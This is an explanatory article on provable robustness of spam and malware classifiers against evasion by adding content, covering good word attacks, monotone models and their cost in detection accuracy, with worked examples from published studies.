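# Provable robustness of classifiers when the attacker's edits are restricted

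## What a robustness guarantee says and what the attacker may change

Spam filters, malware detectors and content moderation systems are classifiers, programs that flag some inputs and pass others. People whose messages or files get flagged have a reason to get past the classifier, and can usually change what they send. *Evasion* means changing an input that a classifier would flag so that it passes but still serves the attacker's purpose. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof called a *certificate* shows that no edit of a stated kind can achieve evasion. The best known of these are monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when any of the features they measure rises. A certificate covers only the stated kinds of edit, so its value depends on whether real attackers keep to them.

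### The good word attack

A statistical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, which was positive if the word was more common in spam than in ordinary mail and negative if it was less common. The filter blocked a message when the sum of its words' weights passed a threshold. A sender could get past the filter without changing the sales pitch by appending words with negative weights until the sum dropped below the threshold.

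Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words that takes. They trained two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One attacker had no access to the filter and ranked words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam. With the best word list, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, though finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to beat for an attacker who could send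 test messages.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. In their trial, an attack that added up to 100 words cut the amount of blocked spam by 63 percent for naive Bayes and by almost 100 percent for maximum entropy. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The recovery lasts only if filters are retrained faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek could only hope would happen.

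The attack still works. The review *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes results in which adding or substituting words sharply reduced filter accuracy, while obfuscation had little effect. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a variant in which the attacker finds "magic words" on one trained model and uses them successfully against models of a different type. Beyond email, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts how inserted content got phishing pages past the classifier then running in Chrome and lowered a PDF malware detector's scores from nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent.

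### Writing down the attacker

A robustness proof needs an *attacker model*, an exact statement of which edits the attacker may make and any limit on their number. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines one for spam. The attacker may insert or obfuscate any words, up to a fixed maximum per message, and may alter every spam message but no legitimate one. An *add-only attacker* may add any amount but may not remove or change what is already there. Herzog and colleagues express this through the *feature map*, the step that turns a file or text into the classifier's numerical input. Their map extracts a set of features, such as permissions and function calls, and the set extracted after an edit must contain every feature extracted before it.

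When an attacker wants to evade detection, the proof only needs to rule out edits that turn a flagged input into a passed one. A spammer, for example, wants spam delivered and gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate email. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses this asymmetry and a similar one in the attacker's edits. An attacker can easily strip Microsoft's signature from a program, but getting malware signed by a trusted party is hard. The guarantee may not make harmless inputs any more robust.

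If that is the only requirement, a filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an adjustable threshold. Moving the threshold far enough makes the guarantee unlimited but reduces accuracy on harmless inputs to zero. A certificate therefore means little without the *detection rate*, which is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

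Much of the research on evasion comes from image recognition, where the usual attacker model limits the size of the change. An altered picture has to look the same to a person, so each pixel may change only a little. The definition of evasion from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, reflects this by mentioning that the change is often minimal. The limit fits malware badly. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the victim never looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so an attacker can double its size without making it any less useful. The program must still run, however, and this is what restricts the attacker. Spam is partly similar, because a reader who has seen the offer may not care about 150 stray words below it. Added length does have drawbacks for the spammer, so a cap on added words can be reasonable,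 but it should be based on those drawbacks and has little to do with what a reader would notice.

### Edits as an order on inputs

Gimenez and colleagues represent the attacker model as a relation between inputs, where x ≤ x′ means that the attacker can turn x into x′ using allowed edits. The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so x ≤ x. If the attacker model sets no limit on the number of edits, then x ≤ x′ and x′ ≤ x″ together imply x ≤ x″. Many pairs of inputs are unrelated. For example, if the attacker can only make additions, it may be impossible to turn either of two messages with different texts into the other.

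Let F be the set of inputs that the classifier flags. The classifier is robust exactly when F is closed under the order, meaning that if x is in F and x ≤ x′, then x′ is also in F. If F is closed, an attacker who starts from a flagged input can only reach other flagged inputs. Otherwise, the attacker can evade the classifier by changing some flagged x into an x′ outside F. This holds for any classifier, whether it is a neural network or a list of banned words.

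For unlimited edits it is enough to check single steps. If no single allowed edit leads out of F, no chain of them does.

Closure also determines the form a robust classifier can take. Suppose the classifier sees only which words a message contains, and the attacker can add any word. Then F consists of some smallest flagged word sets and every set that contains one of them, so the filter is equivalent to a list of rules of the form "flag if all of these words occur". No rule can make an exception for messages that also contain some reassuring word, because the attacker could add that word.

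### A condition that is easier to build

There are too many possible files or messages to check closure by enumerating them. Gimenez and colleagues give a sufficient condition with two parts, which a designer can satisfy separately. The classifier flags x when f(φ(x)) ≥ t, where φ is the feature map, f is the scoring function and t is the threshold.

1. Allowed edits can only raise features: if x ≤ x′, then every number in φ(x′) is at least as large as the matching number in φ(x).
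2. The score can only rise with the features: if no number in v′ is smaller than the matching number in v, then f(v) ≤ f(v′).

Take a flagged x and any x′ that the attacker can make from it. By part 1, no feature of x′ is lower than it was in x. By part 2, f(φ(x′)) ≥ f(φ(x)), and f(φ(x)) is already at least t. So the classifier flags x′ too. The proof places no limit on the number of edits and does not rely on secrecy. Incer and colleagues accordingly grant their attacker full knowledge of the classifier and its parameters. (Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse: with suitable reprocessing of its features, any robust classifier can be written as a monotone one.)

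Suppose two filters each check a message for three features: the word "pills", a link, and the word "meeting". The attacker can add any of these but can't remove any. Filter A gives the features weights of 2, 2 and −3, and Filter B gives them weights of 2, 2 and 0. Both flag a message that scores 3 or more.

| "pills" | link | "meeting" | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0, pass | 0, pass |
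| yes | no | no | 2, pass | 2, pass |
| no | yes | no | 2, pass | 2, pass |
| yes | yes | no | 4, flag | 4, flag |
| no | no | yes | −3, pass | 0, pass |
| yes | no | yes | −1, pass | 2, pass |
| no | yes | yes | −1, pass | 2, pass |
| yes | yes | yes | 1, pass | 4, flag |

Filter A flags a message with "pills" and a link, but the sender can evade it by adding "meeting". Filter B flags both versions, leaving the attacker no further edits to try. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the same ban on negative weights to real spam filters. The restriction is severe even at this size. Of the 256 ways to assign "flag" or "pass" to the eight combinations, only 20 are monotone, including the two that treat all messages alike.

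Both parts of the condition are necessary. A designer might try to keep the information in "meeting" by replacing the third feature with "does not contain *meeting*" and giving it a positive weight. The scoring function is then monotone, but the attacker can lower this feature by adding the word, so part 1 fails and evasion is possible again. Features that measure proportions fail part 1 for the same reason. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of byte histograms, which record what share of a file's readable text each byte value makes up. An attacker who cannot delete any text can still shrink a byte's share by adding text made of other bytes, although this does not lower the byte's count.

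### The error that training cannot remove

Filter B's guarantee makes it less accurate when nobody attacks. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, 300 are spam with "pills" and a link but no "meeting", and 20 are legitimate messages with all three, perhaps from a clinic. Without an attack, Filter A classifies all 320 correctly. A robust filter cannot, because an attacker can add "meeting" to the spam and give it the same features as the clinic's mail. By closure, the filter must either flag both kinds and lose 20 legitimate messages, or pass both and let 300 spam messages through. More data or a larger model would not avoid this choice as long as the features and the attacker model stay the same.

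In general, if a harmful x can be edited into a harmless x′, every robust classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, computed the least possible error of this kind for two classes, over all classifiers at once. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) pictures the problem as a graph: each example is a point, and a line joins two examples of different classes when edits can bring them to a common input. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the calculation to any number of classes. Let p be the share of each example in the data and q the probability that the classifier gets it right under the worst allowed edit. The least error is 1 minus the largest possible sum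 of p × q, where the q values of any group of mutually conflicting examples may add up to at most 1. For the spam and the clinic this gives 20 in 1,000, and a classifier that flips coins does no better. (Work on such bounds goes on; *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) carries them beyond simple error counts.)

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies the same structure in college admissions, where applicants may hide a bad test score. If the college accepts applicants who report only a high score on one test, it also has to accept those who did well on that test and badly on the other, since they will leave out the low score. When the distribution of applicants is known, a minimum cut in a graph gives the best decision rule. The cut separates accepted from rejected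 inputs. Each mistake adds to the cut's weight, and any split that lets a rejected applicant become an accepted one by withholding something has infinite weight.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also observe that, when edits can be chained, nothing is lost by considering only classifiers that give no reason to manipulate. The argument carries over to evasion with a small change. From any classifier, build a new one that flags x exactly when the original flags everything x can be edited into. The new classifier is robust. Against attackers who always find an evading edit when there is one, it catches the same harmful inputs as the original, and it flags no harmless input that the original passed. Applied to Filter A, the construction yields a filter that passes everything, and Filter A itself catches nothing from a spammer who knows about "meeting". Filter A does better than a robust filter only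 against spammers who don't know about the word or don't bother with the edit. There may be many of those in practice, and a robust filter would miss spam from them that Filter A catches.

An edit that serves the attacker often leaves a harmful input harmful. The edited spam is still spam, although its features now match those of the clinic's mail. Herzog and colleagues call the distance between a sample and the detector's representation of it a representation gap, and a feature map that captures more of the sample can reduce the forced error where retraining cannot. In other cases, the attacker model allows edits that would not serve the attacker. For example, a bank's warning to its customers may quote a fraudulent message in full and add a paragraph explaining the fraud. The warning only adds text to the fraudulent message, so a filter certified against all additions must flag the warning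 if it flags the fraud.

### Guarantees for every input and for one input

The closure property covers all inputs, including ones that nobody has written yet, but many certificates cover less. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *global* robustness, which holds for every possible input, from *local* robustness, which holds around a particular input. Developers report local robustness as the share of test examples that have it. For harmful examples, this is the *certified detection rate*, the share that the classifier flags and provably keeps flagging under every allowed edit. The rate on the test set is a good forecast of the rate on future inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set. Malware changes constantly, and Chen and colleagues add that an attacker may choose to start from an input that has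 no certificate.

One way to obtain global guarantees is to search for violations during training. One classifier trained this way looks for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, and the suspicion score it gives a page should never fall when the page runs more background processes. A verifier, a program that checks this property mathematically, looks for a pair of pages that breaks the rule, such as a page with three processes that scores lower than an otherwise identical page with one. Training then resumes with the constraint that this pair must be scored in the right order, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no violation. A detector for Twitter spam accounts trained this way satisfied five such properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4 percent lower than an ordinary model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1 percent higher.

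Global guarantees are not always possible, however. Suppose the attacker may insert, delete or replace one character. If every flagged text had to stay flagged after one such edit, the edited text would also have to stay flagged after another edit, and so on, so a classifier that flagged any text would have to flag them all. A limit on the number of edits therefore requires per-input certificates or a weaker global property. Chen and colleagues define one such property, which requires an input flagged with high confidence to stay flagged, at any confidence, when the attacker changes features that are cheap to change.

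A per-input certificate usually has a radius, the size of the change it covers. Pfrommer and colleagues compute theirs from the score's margin above the threshold and its slope at that point. Their scoring function is convex, meaning it never drops below any of its tangent planes, so the score cannot fall faster than that slope. They divide the margin by the slope and by a constant that limits how far the feature map can stretch a change. The result is a radius within which the input stays flagged. It grows with the margin, so a borderline input has a radius of almost zero.

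Both kinds of certificate differ from the more common evidence of robustness, a failed attack on the classifier. A failed attack is evidence about that attack and its budget, and NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and were then broken by stronger attacks. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented, provided they stay within the attacker model. When these guarantees fail to protect a classifier, it is usually because the attacker makes edits outside that model. Herzog and colleagues accept that removing and disguising features is feasible for Android malware but leave both out of their model. Spammers were already writing "vi@gra" when Lowd and Meek described the good word attack. That spelling removes the word the filter was counting, so a certificate against additions does not apply to it.

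## A malware detector that cannot be evaded by adding features

The two-part condition for robustness requires that allowed edits never lower a feature and that raising a feature never lowers the score. Incer and colleagues built a Windows malware detector to meet this condition. They started from the features of an earlier detector, which found 72 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Other researchers had shown that an attacker who knew the earlier model could evade it by changing five features on average.

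The data came from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products and runs them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Every feature is a yes-or-no flag, such as whether the program imports a certain library or writes to a certain file. Standard software could already keep the score monotone, so the new work was choosing flags that an attacker can't easily change from yes to no.

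### Which way an attacker can move a feature

Incer and colleagues allow any edit that is cheap and carries no risk of breaking the malware, and they let the attacker make any number of them. They sorted the flags into four kinds by asking which way such edits can move each one:

- If cheap edits can't move a flag at all, the detector can use it as it is.
- Some flags can only go from no to yes. An attacker can import a library and never use it, but dropping one that the malware relies on means finding another way to do the same job. The detector can use these flags as long as a "yes" never lowers the score.
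- Some can only go from yes to no, as with Microsoft's signature. The detector reverses these flags, so that "yes" means the signature is missing.
- Some can go both ways. Malware often contacts its operators at an internet address, which they can change by using a proxy. The detector leaves these flags out.

The attacker can't add the signature, so reversing a flag works here, although it failed in the spam example, where the sender could add the word "meeting".

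Incer and colleagues kept eight of the earlier detector's 13 feature categories, at least in part. Besides internet addresses, they dropped the metadata in a file's header and the names of mutexes, which some malware uses as markers to avoid infecting a machine twice. They also dropped short sequences of Windows function calls, because an attacker can remove a sequence just by inserting a useless call in the middle of it.

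Several other categories became usable after a change of encoding.

| Original features | Cheap edit | New encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flags for static imports (listed in the file) and dynamic imports (loaded when the program runs) | Swap one kind for the other | One flag per import, "yes" for either kind |
| One flag for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Switch to another packer | One flag, "yes" if the program uses any packer |
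| One flag for each signer | Strip the signature, or sign with a newly made key | One flag per trusted signer, "yes" if that signature is absent |
| Number of files opened, written, deleted and so on | Perform extra operations | Flags for "at least 2^k operations" (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) |

For imports and packers, the new flag covers all the options that an attacker can easily swap between, so swapping them does not change the flag. The drawback is that the detector no longer has information about which packer a program used. For signatures, a signer counts as trusted only if it signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and also passed a manual check.

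Each flag for a count has to mean "at least" some number. A program that opens 40 files sets the flag for "at least 32", and opening more files can't unset it. A flag for "between 32 and 63" would switch off at the 64th file. Incer and colleagues describe "at least" flags, but their list of the most used features contains names such as "FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4" and "FileWrittenCountFeature_4_8", which look like ranges. The names may be left over from the earlier detector. If the flags are ranges, an attacker could switch one off by writing a few more files, and the proof would not hold for those flags.

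### Keeping a tree's score from falling

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Incer and colleagues used XGBoost, which trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up the numbers from all the trees to get a score. As XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* explains, users can require that the score never fall when a given feature rises and the others stay the same. If this holds for every feature, an attacker can't lower the score by raising several features either, because the same change can be made one feature at a time.

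Suppose a tree splits on whether a program imports a certain library. The "yes" side should not score lower than the "no" side. Checking this only when the split is made is not enough, because later splits could create a leaf on the "no" side that scores higher than a leaf on the "yes" side. XGBoost therefore sets upper and lower bounds on each side's scores, and all later splits on that side inherit them.

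*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM, a similar program, chose its bounds at the time. If the two sides of a split had values of 0.3 and 0.6, the midpoint of 0.45 became the maximum for all later leaves on the lower side and the minimum for those on the upper side.

The proof compares the paths of a program and an edited copy down one tree. The paths are the same until a question has different answers for the two. Since edits can only turn "no" into "yes", the original goes to the "no" side and the copy to the "yes" side. Every leaf on the "no" side is at or below the bound and every leaf on the "yes" side is at or above it, so the copy's number is at least as high as the original's. This is true of each tree, so the sum over all trees is also at least as high for the copy.

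Midpoint bounds are stricter than the proof requires. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, a leaf whose points have a true value of 0.7 must not exceed points with a value of 0.8. A prediction of 0.7 would satisfy that constraint, but the midpoint rule limits it to 0.45. A method that tracks the bounds more exactly reaches 0.7, though it takes longer to train. On a census dataset with three constrained features, the best new method reduced the prediction loss by up to 1 percent early in training and by about 0.1 percent later. According to XGBoost's documentation, two of its training methods may produce needlessly shallow constrained trees, because the constraint can rule out every split under consideration. The training software may therefore cause part of the accuracy loss in monotone tree models. Incer and colleagues constrained about 100,000 features, so this effect could have been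 larger for them than on the census data.

### The cost in detection

The dataset held 1.1 million programs and 5.7 million scans from 2011 to 2014. Incer and colleagues labelled a program malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. To imitate real use, they sorted the scans by date and chose five cut-off dates. For each date, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans, using the labels known at the time, and tested on the next 40,000 scans.

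Averaged over the five dates, the monotone detector caught 61.9 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0 percent. An ordinary XGBoost model caught 74.6 percent at 0.9 percent. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

Incer and colleagues call the average difference of 13 points the cost of security. This difference combines the effects of the monotonicity constraint and of a smaller feature set, because the ordinary model had about 200,000 features and the monotone one about half as many. They report no ordinary model trained on the smaller set, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from each. If most of the loss came from the missing features, the method would cause a much smaller loss in a detector whose features are all hard to remove.

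The loss in accuracy is very different on other datasets. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports the most favourable result, an average accuracy of 99 percent and under 2 percent false positives for monotone classifiers on a small collection of PDF files. On Android apps, Herzog and colleagues measured an F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, out of 100) of 23.9 for monotone trees and 38.1 for ordinary ones, with both models using the same 10,000 features.

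The constraint also doesn't stop a detector from going out of date, and the certificate doesn't help with new malware that the model never flagged. After training on data up to March 2013, the monotone model caught 44.3 percent of the malware in the June 2014 test and the ordinary model caught 46.6 percent, both with false positive rates of about 4 percent. Incer and colleagues conclude that both types of detector need regular retraining.

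### Flagging when either model does

A purely monotone detector misses some of the malware that an ordinary classifier catches when attackers don't try to evade it. Incer and colleagues recover most of these detections by flagging a program if either model flags it.

The certificate still holds for this combination. If the monotone model flags a program, it also flags every version with added features, and one flag is enough. If only the ordinary model flags the program, there is no guarantee. The combined detector's certified detection rate is therefore the detection rate of its monotone part. A rule that required both models to flag a program would lose the certificate, because an attacker could add features until the ordinary model stopped flagging it.

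False alarms also come from both models, so the combined false positive rate is at least the higher of the two rates and at most their sum. In the test from November 2013, a monotone model with a rate of 0.56 percent and an ordinary one with 0.79 percent gave a combined rate of 1.10 percent, because they seldom flagged the same harmless programs. They agreed much more often about malware, catching 55.9 and 69.4 percent of it separately and 72.9 percent together. So an attacker cannot hide about 56 percent of the malware by adding features, while another 17 percent is caught only as long as the attacker doesn't adapt.

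To keep the total false positive rate near 1 percent, each model has to flag fewer programs than it could on its own. In a further test, Incer and colleagues limited the monotone part's false positive rate to about 0.5 percent. The table compares the detection rates of all three detectors, each with a total false positive rate between 0.8 and 1.1 percent.

| Cut-off date | Ordinary | Monotone | Combined | Certified part of combined |
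|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% | 57.1% | 77.9% | 55.3% |
| July 2013 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| November 2013 | 73.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| February 2014 | 69.3% | 56.7% | 66.3% | 47.8% |
| June 2014 | 76.9% | 57.2% | 74.0% | 49.5% |
| Average | 74.6% | 61.9% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

On average, the combined detector matches the ordinary one when nobody is attacking, although this depends heavily on its March 2013 result. On the last three dates, its detection rate was 1 to 3 points lower than the ordinary detector's. Its certified detection rate is about 6 points below that of the monotone model alone.

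Other ways of dividing the false alarms between the two models sacrifice less certified detection. In November 2013, a monotone model with 0.92 percent false positives and 62.0 percent detection was paired with an ordinary model set to raise very few false alarms. Together they caught 70.2 percent of malware at a total false positive rate of 1.10 percent. At the same rate on that date, the monotone detector in the table caught 61.6 percent. The ordinary model therefore added more than 8 points of detection without reducing certified detection. Adding one looks like an easy improvement for a designer who has already accepted a monotone detector.

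### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and says the work of Incer and colleagues inspired it to do so. The first were logistic regression models, which add up weighted features much as the early spam filters did. The monotone version ignores every feature whose weight would count in a file's favour.

When Microsoft described the system in 2019, it was running three monotone models alongside its ordinary ones. They detected less malware overall but caught some that the others missed. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model blocked. This figure is Microsoft's own, and it doesn't show how many of those attacks relied on added content. Microsoft does describe one attack of that kind, in which researchers got well-known malware past a machine learning detector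 by appending many text strings from a computer game.

Defender feeds the results of its models into a stacked ensemble, a further classifier that learns how to combine them, rather than using a plain "either" rule. Whether the certificate still holds depends on how the ensemble combines the results. Suppose it averaged two scores and blocked files above 0.5. A file that scored 0.6 on the monotone model and 0.9 on the ordinary one would average 0.75. If added content pushed the ordinary score down to 0.1, the average would drop to 0.35 and the file would pass, even though the monotone score had stayed at 0.6. For the certificate to hold, the ensemble must either block every file the monotone model flags or consist only of monotone parts. Microsoft's documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" in July 2025.

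### How hard the features are to remove

The proof assumes that attackers can't easily remove certain features. Incer and colleagues support this assumption with arguments about how malware works, but they did not test it by modifying real malware. Their wording is suitably cautious. For example, they say that replacing an import is "likely possible but might not be trivial". They present the detector as a way to make evasion harder and do not claim it is a perfect defence.

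Some of the arguments are strong. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk to encrypt them. The arguments are weaker for flags that refer to a particular file or registry key. The ones that contributed most to the trees' accuracy include writing a file named "lua", opening "SAItest.txt" and setting a registry key named "globaluserid". If the malware's author chose such a name, changing it should be about as easy as changing a mutex name, and Incer and colleagues dropped mutex names because they are easy to change.

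The packer flag was the second most used feature in the trees. Incer and colleagues reason that attackers pack programs for a benefit they would lose by stopping. But the flag depends on three detection tools, and an attacker could clear it while keeping the benefits of packing by using a new packer that none of them recognises. The most used feature was a warning from the security company Symantec, based on how often other people had run the program. To clear it, an attacker would first have to get the program onto many computers, which is harder.

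Microsoft reports that several malware families carried trusted certificates, often because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain them. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, was also signed in a way that Windows would trust. Malware like this would defeat a detector that gave credit for any valid signature. Incer and colleagues' list is much narrower, and an attacker can't get onto it by deceiving a certificate authority. Their assumption would fail if someone stole the signing key of a listed company. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by giving no credit for signatures, but they also lose the evidence that a genuine signature provides.

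The sandbox is a more general weakness. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* that malware may run for a long time before it does anything harmful. If the sandbox stops recording before then, the flags for the harmful file operations, processes and registry changes all stay at "no". Adding code that delays the harm can therefore change these flags from "yes" to "no", and a certificate against added features does not cover that change.

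A detector can keep some of the information in a feature that attackers can move both ways, instead of dropping the feature. Chen and colleagues, including Wagner, who helped design the 2018 detector, define a property called stability for such cases. In a stable detector, changing one easily changed feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant c. If a program's score is more than 3c above the threshold, changing three of these features can't bring it below, but borderline programs get no protection.

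### Scoring a program while it runs

Chistyakov and colleagues, most of them at the security company Kaspersky Lab, designed a monotone detector that monitors a program on the user's machine. It reads a log of the program's actions, updates the score after each line and stops the program if the score gets too high. Delaying the harmful part helps the attacker less here, because the detector is still running when that part begins.

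Ordinary models are awkward for this task because their score can go up and down as the log grows, so a program may look malicious at one moment and harmless at the next. With a monotone model, new lines cannot lower the score, which also stops an attacker from hiding harmful actions among harmless ones.

Chistyakov and colleagues adapted an existing model so that every step has this property:

1. The model turns the log into a graph that links each type of event, such as writing a file, to the arguments that appear with it, such as parts of the file's name. New lines can add points and links but never remove any.
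2. It looks for patterns, each made up of some event types and all the arguments they share. A new argument joins existing patterns, and a new event type creates further patterns without removing the old ones.
3. It converts each pattern into 300 numbers using only non-negative weights, so a pattern that grows can't get lower numbers.
4. For each of the 300 positions, it keeps the highest number found in any pattern. The original model also used the lowest and the average, both of which an attacker could pull down by adding a harmless pattern.
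5. A monotone classifier turns the results, together with counts of common events, into a score.

They trained the models on 2.9 million logs from Kaspersky's sandbox and tested them on 1.2 million. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious log scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On complete logs, the ordinary model reached 0.999998 and the best monotone model 0.993811. The ordinary model therefore put about 2 pairs in a million in the wrong order, and the monotone one about 6 in a thousand. That difference is large for a product that monitors every program on millions of computers, even though both scores are close to 1.

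The ranking reversed when the models had to judge programs as they ran. Chistyakov and colleagues scored each program by the highest value it reached at any point in its log, since a real detector would have stopped it there. The monotone model's result stayed the same, because its score is always highest at the end. In a test on 1,000 logs, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.511, barely better than chance. It had learned to rely on signs of harmless behaviour, so it often gave harmless programs high scores before those signs appeared. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary model, which was trained only on complete logs. However, labels for partial logs would be hard to get, because nobody knows at which line a malicious program becomes recognisable.

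A score that never falls is a problem for harmless programs that run for a long time, because each suspicious-looking action counts against them permanently. The detector also needs data on enough of a program's activity before it can act. In one example, a ransomware program opened, changed and renamed one file after another, and its score crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved the rest of the disk, but not the files it had already encrypted.

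## A spam filter without negative weights

The same kind of guarantee works for email. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, William Fleshman and colleagues trained a spam filter that attackers cannot defeat by adding words. They used logistic regression, the same kind of model as the maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek attacked, and changed it only by not allowing any word to have a negative weight.

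Logistic regression gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and has one further number, the bias. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is the bias and wᵢ is the weight of word i. The filter flags the message if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce errors on labelled mail. The non-negative version adds an operation after each step, which resets any weight below zero to zero. Words typical of spam still get positive weights, while words typical of legitimate mail end up at zero. The bias may be negative, and it has to be, because otherwise no message could score below zero.

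Adding a word changes its xᵢ from 0 to 1, which adds wᵢ to the score. Since wᵢ is never negative, the score can't fall, and a flagged message stays flagged. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* points out that a linear filter gives its lowest score to a message that contains every word with a negative weight and none with a positive weight. Without negative weights, the sender can lower the score only by removing or disguising words.

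### How good words still affect the threshold

Suppose an ordinary filter has learned weights of +2 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −1.8 for "thanks", with a bias of −1. Spam containing "free" and "winner" scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. If the sender adds "meeting" and "thanks", the score falls to −1.3 and the filter lets the message through. If those two words have weights of zero, the score stays at 2.5.

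Setting the two negative weights to zero also affects legitimate mail. A colleague might write "Thanks for the meeting, lunch is free". The ordinary filter scores this message −2.8, but with those weights at zero the score is 1.0 and the message is flagged as spam. If the training data contains many messages like this, training will lower the bias, perhaps to −2.5.

| Words in the message | Ordinary filter | Good words at zero | Good words at zero, bias −2.5 |
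|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner (spam) | 2.5, flag | 2.5, flag | 1.0, flag |
| free, winner, meeting, thanks (spam after the attack) | −1.3, pass | 2.5, flag | 1.0, flag |
| free (spam) | 1.0, flag | 1.0, flag | −0.5, pass |
| free, meeting, thanks (legitimate) | −2.8, pass | 1.0, flag | −0.5, pass |

With the lower bias, the filter accepts the colleague's message, but it also accepts spam whose only suspicious word is "free". According to Fleshman and colleagues, good words still help set the threshold during training, but they do not affect the score of any message.

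### Results on two collections of email

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran public comparisons of spam filters, released large collections of labelled email in 2006 and 2007. Fleshman and colleagues trained an ordinary filter and one without negative weights on each collection. The features recorded whether a message contained each of the 10,000 most common words. The attacker could see the filter's weights and appended the words whose weights were most negative.

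Seven added words were enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter for 2006, and four were enough for 2007. None of the added words helped against the non-negative filters.

| Mail | Filter | Accuracy, no attack | Spam flagged, no attack | Spam flagged under attack | Precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 0% | 97.4% |
| 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
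| 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

Because the guarantee covers every input, a non-negative filter's certified detection rate equals its ordinary detection rate. An earlier defence, from *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008), did worse under attack. Fleshman and colleagues report that it flagged 74.3 percent of attacked spam in the 2006 collection, with a precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) of 77.2 percent.

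The loss of accuracy on clean mail is large, especially for 2006, and the paper doesn't explain why the two years differ so much. Some of the loss may come from using a weighted sum. For example, a rule could flag messages with both "free" and "winner", or both "account" and "password", but pass messages with only one word from each pair. Adding words to a flagged message can't get it past this rule, but no set of weights can express the rule. A more flexible monotone model might therefore lose less accuracy.

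### How much legitimate mail the filter would block

Fleshman and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but we can estimate them from their other figures. The 2006 collection has 24,912 spam messages, and Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, counts 12,910 legitimate ones. The filter flags 82.0 percent of the spam, or about 20,430 messages. If these are 91.2 percent of everything flagged, the filter also flags about 1,970 of the legitimate messages, or 15 percent. For 2007, Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, give 50,199 spam and 25,220 legitimate messages, and the same calculation gives 7 percent. Both estimates assume that the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the whole collection.

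The implied rates for the ordinary filters are about 5 percent for 2006 and 0.2 percent for 2007. The 2006 rate is uncertain because the published accuracy is 96.5 percent, while the published precision and detection rate imply an accuracy of about 97.8 percent.

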